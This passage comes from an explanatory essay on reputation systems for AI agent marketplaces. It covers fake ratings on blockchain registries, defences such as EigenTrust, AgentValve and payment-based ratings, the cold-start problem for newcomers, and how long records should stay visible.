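| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
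| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared source of money doesn't prove that reviewers have the same owner, since many unrelated people get their first funds from the same cryptocurrency exchange. The researchers excluded funding from smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) but describe no exception for exchanges. The flagged groups may therefore include honest reviewers, and they may also leave out attackers who funded each address from a different source.

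The behaviour of some groups is stronger evidence. On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses that each gave perfect ratings to ten agents, and 79 of those addresses were never active again. On BSC, 20 addresses with the same funder submitted 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. Nearly three-quarters of their ratings were exactly 70.

Not all of the flagged ratings look like attempts to win customers. On Ethereum, flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the agents that had a listed service and at least one rating. Among those that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 15.9 points, which suggests that someone was promoting agents that clients might hire. But on BSC, removing flagged ratings usually raised the scores of agents that also had other ratings. On Base, flagged reviewers also rated thousands of agents with no registration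 file, which clients would have had little reason to consider. Many of these ratings were probably automated filler.

Whatever the motive, the scores are of little use to a client. The researchers compared 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base and found almost no correlation between the two sets of scores (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

A later count shows the same concentration among raters. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey with data updated to 1 September 2026, reports 505,567 feedback submissions from only 21,872 addresses. One address had written all the feedback on the Gnosis blockchain. On BSC, 108 addresses had submitted 29,626 ratings. That total had barely grown since May, although the number of registered agents there had more than tripled.

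Fake ratings are also cheap compared with the business they could attract. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median agent received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of one rating. A bad record can do little to deter cheating if an agent can repair it for a fraction of a cent. However, the study did not measure whether clients lost money by relying on manipulated scores.

### Open registries and human platforms

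ERC-8004 is close to a worst case because it has no operator to delete fake ratings and leaves the filtering to its users. It is also new, and Shen and colleagues suggest that many people registered agents hoping for free tokens. A marketplace that controls its own accounts and payments can block duplicate accounts and accept ratings only from customers, so the 90.6% figure does not predict its share of fake reviewers. But people have the same incentive to fake ratings in any system where a good rating is worth more than it costs to fake.

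Human platforms have this problem despite their stronger controls. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) found that Yelp's software had filtered out about 16% of restaurant reviews as suspicious. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) followed Amazon sellers who bought reviews through Facebook groups. The products' ratings rose briefly, but after the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased. This suggests that the purchased reviews had mostly promoted poor products.

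Real customers can also make ratings less informative by being too generous. Zervas, Proserpio and Byers examined more than 600,000 Airbnb properties in *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb* and found that nearly 95% had an average of 4.5 or 5 stars. Scores this similar do little to distinguish a good host from a mediocre one.

Ratings are generous partly because people fear retaliation. If a buyer complains first, the seller can give the buyer a bad rating in return. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013) studied this problem in *Engineering Trust*, using data from eBay and other sites as well as laboratory markets. They tested blind feedback, where neither side sees the other's rating before giving its own, and a one-sided system in which buyers could also rate sellers without being rated back. Both made feedback more informative and trade more efficient.

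Airbnb later tested blind reviews in a large experiment, which Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) describe in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems*. Guests and hosts wrote more reviews, retaliated less and gave lower ratings. But the change did not help guests avoid bad hosts, so making feedback more honest does not always lead to better choices.

The ERC-8004 registries publish ratings immediately, along with the rater's address. An agent that both buys and sells could therefore face retaliation for an honest complaint. Blind feedback would address this, but it would not stop an owner who controls both sides of an exchange from faking feedback.

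### Averages that ignore extreme ratings

A trimmed average reduces the influence of a few extreme ratings by discarding a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings and averaging the rest. Suppose an agent has ratings of 88, 90, 91, 92 and 95, and a rival adds −155,000. Discarding the highest and lowest ratings leaves an average of 90.25. A median, the middle rating, withstands even more fake ratings but fails when they outnumber the real ones, a risk on BSC and Base, where more than nine in ten ratings came from flagged reviewers.

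The site can also count each reviewer only once per agent. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. With this limit, an attacker would need to use more addresses, which is a small obstacle when each additional rating costs less than a cent.

Trimming the highest and lowest ratings requires more ratings than many agents have. Rated agents on Ethereum had two ratings on average, and discarding one at each end would leave none. Trimming also removes real warnings. If an agent cheats one client in 20 and receives nineteen ratings of 100 and one of 0, its plain average is 95. Discarding the top and bottom tenth raises the average to 100, so the agent can keep cheating at this rate without hurting its score.

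### Ratings backed by a payment

A site can require proof that the rater paid the agent. Before accepting a rating, it checks that the payment went from the rater to the agent, was made before the rating and hasn't been used for another one. This would exclude almost all the ratings in the registries, since 98.7% to 100% of those on the three blockchains came with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made any of the kind of payment used by x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a service as part of a web request.

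A payment rule would also exclude feedback from some honest clients. Many payments on Base pass through a shared escrow account that holds the money until the job is done, and the researchers could not reliably match these payments to registered agents. The rule also excludes anyone an agent refused to serve, because a refusal leaves no receipt, even though refusals are exactly what the record has to show in the donation game.

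Payments can also be fake. An attacker who pays his own agent gets the money back and loses only the transaction fee, so even a verified payment shows only that money moved. Shen and colleagues examined x402 payments on Base and found that on 4 December 2025, someone repeatedly split $9,997 in half as it moved between addresses. At least 42% of that day's volume was the same money counted repeatedly.

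A marketplace can make fake purchases expensive by taking a commission. If the marketplace keeps 10%, a fake purchase of $100 costs the attacker $10. Honest agents pay the same commission on every sale.

### A network of five accounts

The defences described so far judge each rating separately. Another approach starts with parties that a client already has reason to trust and follows their transactions outward. Fake accounts can trade with each other any number of times, but they matter only if an honest party has also dealt with them.

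Suppose a network has five accounts: a client, an honest agent, a cheat and two fakes that the cheat controls. The client and the honest agent have each bought $30 of work from the other. The honest agent has also bought $10 of work from the cheat and was satisfied. The cheat and its fakes have sent $1,000 back and forth.

| Buyer | Seller | Satisfied purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Honest agent | $30 |
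| Honest agent | Client | $30 |
| Honest agent | Cheat | $10 |
| Cheat | Each fake | $1,000 |
| Each fake | Cheat | $1,000 |

A ranking by total sales would put the cheat first, with $2,010, and each fake ahead of the honest agent.

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed one of the best-known alternatives for file-sharing networks in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003). Each member counts its good and bad experiences with every other member and subtracts the bad from the good. It replaces negative results with zero and divides its trust among the others in proportion to what remains. The algorithm then repeatedly passes trust along these links. At each step, it returns a fixed share a to members chosen in advance as trustworthy:

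new trust = (1 − a) × trust passed on by others + a × starting trust.

Let the client be the only starting point, let a be 0.2, and use dollars instead of the number of good experiences. The honest agent then passes three-quarters of its trust to the client and a quarter to the cheat. After enough steps, the scores settle at these values:

| | Without fakes | With two fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Client | 0.51 | 0.38 |
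| Honest agent | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Cheat | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Both fakes together | – | 0.14 |

The fakes double the cheat's score, because the cheat passes trust to them and most of it comes back. But a thousand fakes would give the cheat the same score as two fakes, 0.17. All the trust held by the cheat and its fakes still comes from the honest agent, which still scores higher.

EigenTrust depends on choosing the starting members well. It also gives a member that others have had mostly bad experiences with the same score as one they have never dealt with.

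### Trust with a spending limit

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses trust to limit how much money is at risk. Each satisfied purchase creates a link from buyer to seller with a capacity equal to the price. A buyer can make a new payment only if a chain of links, or several chains together, has enough free capacity to cover it. The money goes directly to the seller, while the system reserves the same amount of capacity on every link in the chain.

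A payment from the client to one of the fakes goes through the honest agent and then the cheat. The links have capacities of $30, $10 and $1,000, so she can pay at most $10. While a $10 payment is pending, she cannot pay the cheat or the other fake, because both chains need the same $10 link. Adding a thousand fakes or a million dollars of fake trade would not change that limit.

Suppose the fake takes the $10 and delivers nothing. When the client complains, the system permanently removes $10 of capacity from every link in the chain. The link from the honest agent to the cheat falls to zero, and the whole group loses access to her. A positive report would have released the capacity and created a direct link of $10 from the client to the fake.

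Zhang and colleagues compared AgentValve's spending limit with two rules that based limits on the number or value of positive ratings. With 10,000 fake accounts, those rules exposed clients to 10,000 times the original risk, while AgentValve's limit stayed the same.

The cheat still profits in the example, because it earned $10 from the honest agent for real work and then stole another $10. It can restore the link by doing more honest work, so the system limits the money at risk at any one moment but not total losses over time. If a client doesn't report the fraud before the deadline, the cheat also keeps its capacity, because the system treats silence as neutral feedback.

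False complaints can also damage innocent agents. A malicious buyer can pay an honest seller through a long chain and then complain, which removes capacity from every link. Zhang and colleagues limit this damage by capping chain length and requiring attackers to pay honest agents before reaching others through them. With at most ten links in a chain, an attacker can destroy up to $9 of trust between honest agents for each dollar it has paid them.

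This protection also prevents many honest deals. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 accounts from Ethereum transactions between 29 January and 2 August 2026 and tested 100 payments of up to about $12. Even with the loosest limits they tried, only half went through, and another 44% failed because no route could have carried them. In a denser artificial network of 8,192 accounts, all 100 payments succeeded, so more payments may succeed as a market grows.

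Fees are another obstacle. The researchers estimate that authorising a common payment on Ethereum costs $0.04 to $0.21. That fee is reasonable for a $12 translation but not for typical payments between AI agents, which are often a cent or less.

### Ratings from payment histories

For markets with such small payments, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, rate providers from existing payments, without asking anyone for feedback. To rate an unfamiliar provider for a buyer, they find other customers of the providers she already uses and check where else those customers have spent money. In the strictest version, the rating is the largest flow of trust that can reach the new provider through these payment links.

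Suppose the cheat wants to impress a buyer who has paid an honest provider $30. It can have a fake customer pay the same provider $10 and then send $1,000 to the cheat. The smallest payment on the route is $10, so the cheat's rating from this route is 10. To raise it to 20, the fake customer would have to pay the honest provider another $10, which the cheat would not get back.

To meet AgentValve's entry condition, a cheat must do work that satisfies an honest party. Anduin only requires the cheat to become a customer of an honest provider, so it can buy a better rating without ever doing a good job.

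Ramji and colleagues tested their method on 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, from March to August 2026. In a simulated attack on 813 buyers, getting a fake provider to the top of a buyer's recommendations cost about 20% of what the buyer had spent, compared with 0.9% under a common method that recommends what similar customers bought. An attacker with many targets might pay less for each, because one payment to a popular provider creates routes from all of that provider's customers.

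These figures come from a less strict version of the rating. It put the provider a buyer chose next in first place for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a simple ranking by number of customers. But buyers may not be satisfied with the provider they choose, and the rating counts a payment for bad work as much as one for good work until the payment is too old to be included.

Anduin also gives no ratings to a buyer who has never paid anyone. For other buyers, a provider they haven't used stays unrated until it shares a customer with one of their existing providers, however good its work is.

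## How visible records affect newcomers

A provider without a rating may do better work than its rivals and still get no orders. Clients choose by record, so they pass over the newcomer, which then gains no record and is passed over again. This cold-start trap can arise even when nobody can change names and every newcomer is honest, as long as clients are unsure how good a newcomer is.

### Why no client wants to go first

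Suppose hiring an established translator leaves a client 10 better off. A newcomer who charges the same is equally likely to leave her 14 or 2 better off, an average of 8. If she has only one job, she hires the established translator because she would gain 2 less on average with the newcomer.

Her review, however, would show other clients whether the newcomer is a good translator. They could then hire him if he is and avoid him if he isn't, which would leave each of them 12 better off on average instead of 10. Twenty clients who read the review would gain an extra 40 in total from a trial that cost the first client 2, but she has no way to charge them for it. She may gain little even if she has more jobs to offer, because a translator with a proven record can raise his price by up to 4 and keep the benefit himself.

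*Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2013) models why firms hire too few novices. Hiring anyone has a fixed cost, such as the time it takes to explain the job, and firms hire only workers whose expected output covers that cost immediately. The market would do better if firms also hired some novices whose expected output falls short, because a few of them would turn out to be very good. But since everyone can see how well a worker did, the novices who do well receive the later gain as higher wages, while the firm that first hired them bears the cost.

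A newcomer could pay for the trial himself by lowering his price. In the example, a discount of slightly more than 2 would be enough. This fails if his normal price is below 2, since he would then have to pay the client to hire him. Very low prices can also drive away the best newcomers, who have other work.

### First jobs for 952 workers

Pallais tested the idea on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work. She invited data-entry workers who charged $3 an hour or less to apply for a ten-hour job copying census records into a spreadsheet. Of the 3,767 who applied, she hired 952 at random. About three-quarters of those she hired had never had a job on the site.

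She gave everyone who did the work a public rating from one to five. Half of the workers could receive only a short, friendly comment with the rating. Workers in the other half who scored at least four received a detailed comment on their speed, accuracy, punctuality and how well they had followed instructions.

| In the next two months | Not hired by Pallais | Hired, short comment | Hired, eligible for a detailed comment |
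|---|---|---|---|
| New workers who found a job | 12% | 30% | no significant further change |
| New workers' average earnings | $10 | $27 | no significant further change |
| Experienced workers who found a job | 55% | 53% | 69% |
| Experienced workers' average earnings | $121 | $101 | $187 |

Getting one job and one rating more than doubled new workers' chances of finding further work. Experienced workers did not benefit significantly from another rating with a short comment, but they did benefit from one with a detailed comment. Most ratings were too high to be of much use on their own, as on Airbnb. Before the experiment, 64% of low-paid data-entry workers received a rating of exactly five.

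The timing suggests that the ratings caused the improvement. For nine to eleven days, other employers could see that someone had hired these workers but not how they had performed. During the week of the job, the workers were no more likely to get other work than those she had not hired, but in the week after the ratings appeared, they got significantly more.

Among workers who scored four or five, a detailed comment lowered earnings over two months by about $35 if it revealed a missed deadline, and raised them by about $24 if it showed that the worker had met the deadline.

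The newcomers might have gained work only by taking it from others. To check this, Pallais compared job categories that the experiment affected strongly with those it barely affected. Employment grew in the strongly affected categories by about 950 hours a week, almost as much as the extra hours of the workers she had hired, so they seem to have displaced few others. Wages in those categories fell, however, and employers probably gained partly by paying established workers less. She estimates that the gains exceeded all costs by at least $2,700 within six months, even though the census data was of no use to her. The comparison between categories was not random, so this estimate is less certain than the effects on individual workers.

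### One dealer under eight names

On eBay, newcomers were at a much smaller disadvantage. For *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) worked with an established postcard dealer who had a net score above 2,000 and only one negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and assembled 200 pairs of similar lots. He sold one randomly chosen lot from each pair through his established account and the other through a new one.

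In the 198 usable pairs, the established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more to the established account. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% less to 19% more. Some of the premium may have come from personal experience with the seller, because previous customers made up 24% of the bidder-and-lot combinations on the established account and 11% on the new ones.

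The new accounts could therefore still make sales and build a record. One reason may be that auction bidders can pay an unknown seller less, whereas a client who hires an unknown freelancer also risks her own time. At the median price of $14.99, the new seller's disadvantage was about $1.23 per lot.

A disadvantage this small is good for honest newcomers, but it gives little protection against cheats who come back. Suppose a seller takes $14.99 for postcards he never sends and then opens a new account. If he earns $1.23 less per lot under the new name, the lower prices would cancel out what he stole only after about twelve sales.

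Early ratings also made little difference. The new accounts collected between 5 and 17 positive ratings during the experiment, but their prices did not measurably improve. In a second test with 35 pairs, accounts with one or two negative ratings sold about as well as those with none. Resnick and colleagues suspect that few buyers looked past the net score on the listing page, which hardly differed between the accounts. The second test was also too small to detect a modest effect.

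### Records and prejudice

A record could reduce discrimination if clients treat members of a group badly because they expect poor work from them. The formula for a client's estimate in the section on how people treat AI partners shows how large this reduction can be. Suppose members of two groups do equally good work, but a client expects good work from one group 80% of the time and from the other 60% of the time, and gives these beliefs the weight of ten observed jobs.

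| Jobs on each provider's record | Gap between her estimates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 points |
| 10 | 10 points |
| 90 | 2 points |

A long record nearly removes the trust gap for those who have one. Newcomers from the less trusted group still face the full gap, and if it stops clients from hiring them, they never complete the ten or ninety jobs that would correct the clients' mistake. Public records could even hide this problem, because the group's rated members would be doing well.

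This is an inference from the formula. Neither the oDesk nor the eBay experiment was designed to measure discrimination. The calculation also assumes fair reviews. If clients rate the same work 20 points lower when someone from the second group does it, a longer record won't close that gap. A client who dislikes dealing with a group may also ignore good evidence about its members, much as people at first avoided labelled bots even though they didn't expect less from them.

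### Fifty LLM shippers and their favourite carrier

The feedback loop could get stronger when software chooses the seller, because many buyers may use the same model and so prefer the same seller. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market with 50 shippers run by language models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The shippers each had one load to send per day for 30 days, and they chose among 20 carriers, some of which started without reviews.

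Each shipper saw the carriers' prices, sizes and ratings and ranked its top three. The load went to the first of these that still had room that day. If all three were full, nobody carried it and the shipper paid for the delay. Shippers reviewed every completed delivery. Carriers that had to turn loads away raised their prices.

Under the standard conditions, where all shippers used OpenAI's model, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices on the first day. The top three carriers together received 79% on average. Given the same set of carriers, models from all three companies chose the same one most often, so mixing models would not have sent much work to newcomers. But the shippers also shared one set of instructions, and real companies' agents would probably differ more.

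By the end of the month, the top three carriers' share of first choices had fallen to about 42%, and newcomers had found work. One carrier was reliable 90% of the time but started with a rating of 0.25 after four unlucky reviews. It went on to carry 81 loads and finished with a rating of 0.84.

In their introduction, Ezaki and colleagues attribute this to high prices at the crowded carriers, but their own test suggests that limited capacity was the main cause. When they made prices adjust at a fifth of the normal speed, carriers that had started without ratings still carried 160 loads, compared with 196 at normal speed. Some of the loads that full carriers rejected went to carriers without a record. Rising prices made this happen sooner, but the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight, and the shippers' gains halved.

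Newcomers also had an easier start than they would in most markets, because a shipper lost nothing by trying an unreliable carrier. A carrier's reliability affected its reviews but not its deliveries.

### When the favourite is never full

A company whose AI agent becomes popular can run more copies of it if it can get enough computing power. If the favourite carriers in the simulation could have expanded in the same way, no shipper would have needed its second choice, and the favourites would have collected nearly all the reviews.

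Prices would not have helped newcomers either. Each day, a carrier in the model changes its price by 10% of the gap between demand and its capacity, measured as a share of that capacity. With almost unlimited capacity, it would cut its price by nearly 10% a day until it reached the minimum, 63% of its starting price, after about five days. Unrated carriers with the same capacity would cut theirs too, so the favourite's popularity would give them no price advantage. Ezaki and colleagues did not simulate this case, which is extrapolated from their rules.

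But unlimited capacity alone does not keep newcomers out. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026), ten simulated users chose among language models that answered factual questions. Users learned only from the answers they received themselves and occasionally tried a model at random. Six models competed for the first half of each simulation, and a seventh joined for the second half.

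Qwen3, the most accurate model, entered late in one simulation, and DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked fourth, entered late in the other. The same seven models competed in the second half of both simulations, so readers can compare each late entrant's share of questions as a newcomer with its share as an established competitor.

| Share of questions in the second half | Present from the start | Joined halfway |
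|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 57.8% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.6% | 12.0% |

Arriving late seems to have made little difference to the middling model. The best model, Qwen3, ended up with a much smaller share than when it started with the others, but it still quickly overtook every established rival. With only ten users, chance may explain part of these differences.

Kim and colleagues built two advantages for newcomers into the simulation. Users sometimes explored other models, and they could tell at once whether an answer was correct. The simulation also had no public ratings to steer users towards established models. A client who buys a translation in a language she can't read can't tell whether it is correct, and a public ranking gives her a reason not to explore.

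Language models that buy on someone's behalf may not pay enough attention to records to shut newcomers out. In the market for expert advice that Erlei and Meub studied, LLM consumers chose mainly by price, and the GPT-4o buyers in Lei's simulated market bought products regardless of ratings. Both newcomers and known cheats can easily sell to such buyers. If developers train buying agents to give records more weight, they will strengthen sellers' incentive to behave well, but they will probably also make it harder for newcomers to find a first customer.

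### Human and AI newcomers

New human freelancers cannot count on getting work when established freelancers are busy, either. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms*, cite an estimate of 160 million registered workers on online labour markets and note that workers far outnumber jobs at any time. A client whose favourite freelancer is busy can usually find another with a good record.

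Once clients start coming, an AI agent can build a record much faster than a person. A freelancer who completes two jobs a month needs almost four years to reach 90 jobs, while an agent that handles a hundred orders a day gets there in less than a day. An agent can also afford to offer free trials, because an extra job costs its principal little, and it has no rent to pay while it waits for its first customer.

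An AI agent may also start with the good reputation of its developer or principal. People can borrow a reputation too. On oDesk, some newcomers joined agencies, where an established worker vouched for them and took a percentage of their pay. Pallais cites earlier research finding that agency members were much more likely to get a first job and earned more in it. The advantage disappeared once clients could see feedback on the workers themselves.

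Other AIs' reputations can also hurt a new AI agent. Manoli and colleagues found that one AI's misconduct lowered people's opinion of other AIs, and a new agent has no record of its own to counter that. Where clients are not prejudiced against machines, an AI newcomer probably still has an easier start than a human one. But none of these experiments put human and AI newcomers in the same market with visible individual histories, so the size of the difference is unknown.

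### Help for newcomers and its abuse

A site can give newcomers a starting score, guarantee that some clients see them, pay for their first jobs or accept a certificate from another organization. A cheat who returns under a new name can claim the same help, and an AI agent can do this repeatedly because it can open new accounts so easily.

A starting score keeps newcomers from appearing at the bottom of a ranking. If the starting score is 80, any agent with a lower score gains by rejoining under a new name. Dues high enough to prevent this would cancel out the starting score's benefit to newcomers.

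Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose ranking AI agents by a combination of how much other agents use them and how well they perform. The usage score works much like EigenTrust, except that every agent gets a share of the starting trust, even if nobody has ever hired it. Suppose this starting trust makes up 15% of the total usage score and is divided equally among 1,000 honest agents. Someone who registers another 1,000 identities would then receive half of it, or at least 7.5% of the total, before doing any work.

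Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest giving verified agents a larger baseline. They would also limit new identities' influence at first and let it grow over time, unless the newcomers put down a stake or supply technical proof of what software they run. These rules slow down returning cheats, but also honest newcomers who have neither the money nor the proof.

A cheat can also exploit guaranteed exposure by opening many accounts. Suppose a site reserves 50 orders a month for new accounts and divides them equally. If ten honest newcomers open one account each and one cheat opens 90, the cheat gets 45 of the orders.

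A milder version shows each client a short, random selection of providers. In the freight simulation, when each list had five of the twenty carriers, every carrier appeared on a quarter of lists, whatever its rating. With OpenAI's model, the top three carriers received about 26% to 31% of first choices when lists had up to ten names, and 43% when lists had all twenty. Shippers also gained more from short lists, because fewer of them crowded onto the same carriers. If providers had unlimited capacity, this benefit would disappear, and clients would sometimes miss the best provider. A cheat with many accounts would also appear on more lists.

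Subsidised trials have the best evidence, at least for people. Pallais spent an average of $16.64 to hire each worker, and after six months these workers had earned about $66 more on average than those she had not hired. But even on oDesk, 5% of the people she hired charged for their time without ever sending her the data. Of those who did send it, 30% got more than a third of the cells wrong. An AI agent could collect such a payment repeatedly under new names.

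A site can limit its losses by giving newcomers test jobs with known answers and paying only for correct work. It can also choose tasks that give the agent no access to money or confidential data. Testing software agents this way would be cheap enough to do for every newcomer. The tests would show whether an agent can do the work, but not whether it will remain honest once it has that access.

Outside certification also measures skill more easily than character. Freelancers on oDesk could take about 300 different skills tests, and the new workers in Pallais's sample had passed an average of 2.7. Still, only 12% of those she didn't hire found a job in the following two months. The tests may have helped a little, but they did not replace a first rating.

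Certificates might be more useful for AI agents than for people, because one test can cover every copy of the same agent. But a cheat can run the certified agent again under a new name, so the certificate must also identify the principal, the person or firm behind the agent. A site that knows the principal can also give newcomer help only once to each person or firm. A new translator would then get the full starting score and a paid trial, but a company opening its hundredth account would get neither and would have to rely on the record of its other ninety-nine.

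## What full histories reveal and how much of the past to show

A long history helps clients predict what an AI agent will do, but it also shows strangers what its principal has done. Riley (2026), in *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*, argues that an assistant becomes useful only when it can manage someone's finances, email and other digital affairs. If a public record lists all of such an assistant's deals, a reader might learn that the principal has paid a kidney specialist and an employment lawyer. The times of the deals show roughly when she works and sleeps. The record of a company's agent can reveal the company's suppliers, its order volumes and the prices it accepts.

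Leaving out the principal's name gives little protection if one delivery or known purchase links the account to her. Some of this information is already public. The 66 million x402 payments that Ramji and colleagues used to rate providers show which address paid which provider, when, and how much.

### A buyer's highest price

Suppose a translation costs a seller 40 and is worth 100 to a buyer whose AI agent negotiates for her. Sellers who know nothing about her ask for 70, so buyer and seller each gain 30. Now suppose her record shows that she paid 90 for a similar job and turned down an offer at 105. The next seller infers that her limit lies between those figures and asks for 90. The total gain is still 60, but she now gets 10 and the seller gets 50.

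Visible prices can also stop her from trading. Suppose she has no record yet and a seller offers to do an urgent job for 90. Accepting would gain her 10, so she would accept if the price stayed private. But if the next seller reads the record and asks for 90 instead of 70, she loses 20 in the next round, which is worth 18 today at d = 0.9. She is better off refusing, and a deal that would have created a gain of 60 doesn't happen.

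A site can avoid this by publishing whether the two sides kept their agreement and leaving out the price. However, AgentValve and Anduin, two of the defences against fake feedback, rely on the size of past payments. To use them, the site would have to keep the amounts private and publish only the result it calculates from them.

### How people act when others can see

People often behave more generously when others can identify them. Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues tested this in *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (2013) with 2,413 customers of an electricity company. The company wanted volunteers for a programme that prevents blackouts. Participation tripled when neighbours could see who had signed up, an effect more than four times as large as that of a $25 payment.

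Other audiences may approve of something less useful than volunteering. In *How Does Peer Pressure Affect Educational Investments?* (2015), Bursztyn and Jensen studied high-school computer courses that introduced a leaderboard of the best performers. Performance fell by 24% overall and by 40% among the previous top students, who were most likely to appear on the leaderboard. In a separate experiment, the researchers offered students a free course to prepare for a university entrance test. In non-honours classes, sign-up was 11 percentage points lower when classmates would learn of the decision.

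Some people would rather withdraw than let others judge them. In *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) let participants either divide $10 with a stranger or leave with $9, in which case the stranger would never learn there had been money to share. About a third left, although they could have stayed and kept all $10. When the stranger would not find out even if they stayed, almost nobody gave up $1 to leave.

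None of these studies involved AI agents or a lasting score, but they suggest that a public record may encourage principals to behave well in the deals they accept while discouraging some deals altogether. For example, a principal might stop using her agent for medical errands, and that loss would not appear in any count of how often recorded agents cooperate.

### How long a bad record should last

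To deter cheating, a record has to last only long enough to make cheating unprofitable. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.9, a refuser whom nobody helps for T rounds loses 18 × (1 − 0.9^T). If every refusal is recorded, she loses 1.8 from a single round of exclusion, which exceeds the 1 she gained by refusing. If only one refusal in ten is recorded, the exclusion has to last eight rounds. A permanent record is unnecessary for deterrence and would raise the loss from an accidental refusal from about 10 to 18.

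This calculation covers how records discipline agents, but not how they help clients with selection. Some agents are bad whatever their incentives, and clients can no longer avoid these agents once a site deletes their records.

*Bankruptcy* (Elul and Gottardi, 2015) examines the same trade-off in lending. In their model, entrepreneurs borrow repeatedly for risky projects. Lenders cannot tell whether a failed borrower was unlucky or lazy, but they can see past defaults until the law requires their removal. Erasing defaults makes borrowers less careful at first, because failure hurts them less. After a default, however, erasure gives them a reason to make the next project succeed. If a default shut them out for good, they would have no future credit to protect.

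Erasing defaults increases total gains in this model when borrowers have strong enough incentives to work and not too many of them are risky. If laziness is the main problem, or if risky borrowers are common, erasure mostly protects people who will default again. Lenders never forget defaults voluntarily, because each prefers to turn away anyone known to have defaulted. Clients who can copy a marketplace's records may likewise choose not to forget them.

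There is some evidence that lenders respond when old records are erased. The American Economic Association's *Are credit histories too revealing?* (2015) describes data from Musto on Americans whose credit reports lost an old bankruptcy in 1997 or 1998. These people got many more new credit cards in the following months. This shows that the record had kept them from getting credit, but not that lending to them was a good idea. Elul and Gottardi also note that countries where defaults stay on record forever tend to have less credit, although these countries may differ in many other ways.

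### Deleting praise before complaints

In the main model of *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021), each seller is either good or bad and does not choose how hard to work. A seller's type occasionally changes by chance, much as an AI agent may get better or worse when its principal replaces the model. Suppose that 40% of sellers are good, that a good product is worth 2 to a buyer and a bad one nothing, and that either product costs the seller 1. An unknown seller's product is then worth 0.8 on average, too little to cover the cost.

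If records last forever, trade in this market eventually stops. After a complaint, buyers know that the seller was bad. As time passes, the chance that he has become good rises towards 40% but never exceeds it, so nobody buys from him again and he can never earn a new review. Every good seller eventually turns bad, receives a complaint and drops out.

Trade can continue if the site deletes records at the right times. Complaints have to stay long enough to keep bad sellers out of the group without records, so that buyers are willing to try someone from it. Praise has to disappear quickly, so that good sellers rejoin this group and raise its average quality. When sellers hardly ever change, trade requires

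(1 + m × T₋) × e^(−m × T₊) ≥ (1 − μ) / (μ × (θ − 1)).

Here m is the number of chances to sell per month, T₋ and T₊ are how many months complaints and praise stay visible, μ is the share of good sellers, and θ is the value of a good product when its cost is 1. With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 1.5. If a seller has one chance to sell per month and complaints last 12 months, praise can last at most 2.2 months. Keeping complaints for 24 months raises this limit only to 2.8 months. Praise has the stronger effect because it brings new sales, which bring new praise, so a good seller can stay out of the unrated group for much longer than T₊.

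Elul and Gottardi recommend almost the opposite: forgetting defaults and keeping records of successful repayment. The two models start from different markets. Forgetting defaults works in Elul and Gottardi's model when the average borrower is fairly good, whereas Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's market collapses because the average seller is bad. When most sellers are good, trade in their model survives under a wide range of rules.

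An open registry full of worthless agents is closer to the second case, so clearing complaints early would be risky. But keeping complaints on record for a long time helps only if bad sellers can't rejoin the unrated group under new names. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo also assume all feedback is honest, so their time limits don't account for fake praise or malicious complaints.

Deleting praise means that good work earns no lasting distinction for sellers who choose how hard to work. In an extension where effort improves quality, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo find that sellers still make the effort if it is not too burdensome, because a complaint would keep them out of the market for a while.

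### Cheating outside the window

A site can also show only an agent's most recent rounds. Suppose an agent handles 100 of its clients' money each round for a fee of 6 and could steal 70 instead. Stealing earns it 64 more than honest service in that round, but clients then stay away until the theft is no longer shown, which costs the agent 6 per round. With a discount factor of d = 0.95, the lost fees total 63.8 if the site shows 16 rounds and 66.3 if it shows 17. If the site shows fewer than 17 rounds, the agent profits by stealing, waiting until the theft is no longer shown, and stealing again.

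*Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) models an opportunistic agent whose new clients see only the last few rounds of its conduct. The agent gains trust gradually, even though its current clients know it is opportunistic. They deal with it anyway and raise its reputation, which harms less informed clients who come later. A series of satisfied clients is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it appears, because they may have expected the agent to cheat someone else.

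Showing customers only the mechanic's recent history does not necessarily stop her from performing useless tune-ups to prove her honesty. *Essays on reputation and repeated games* finds that if that history is long enough and she is patient, the same harmful behaviour returns as with a full history.

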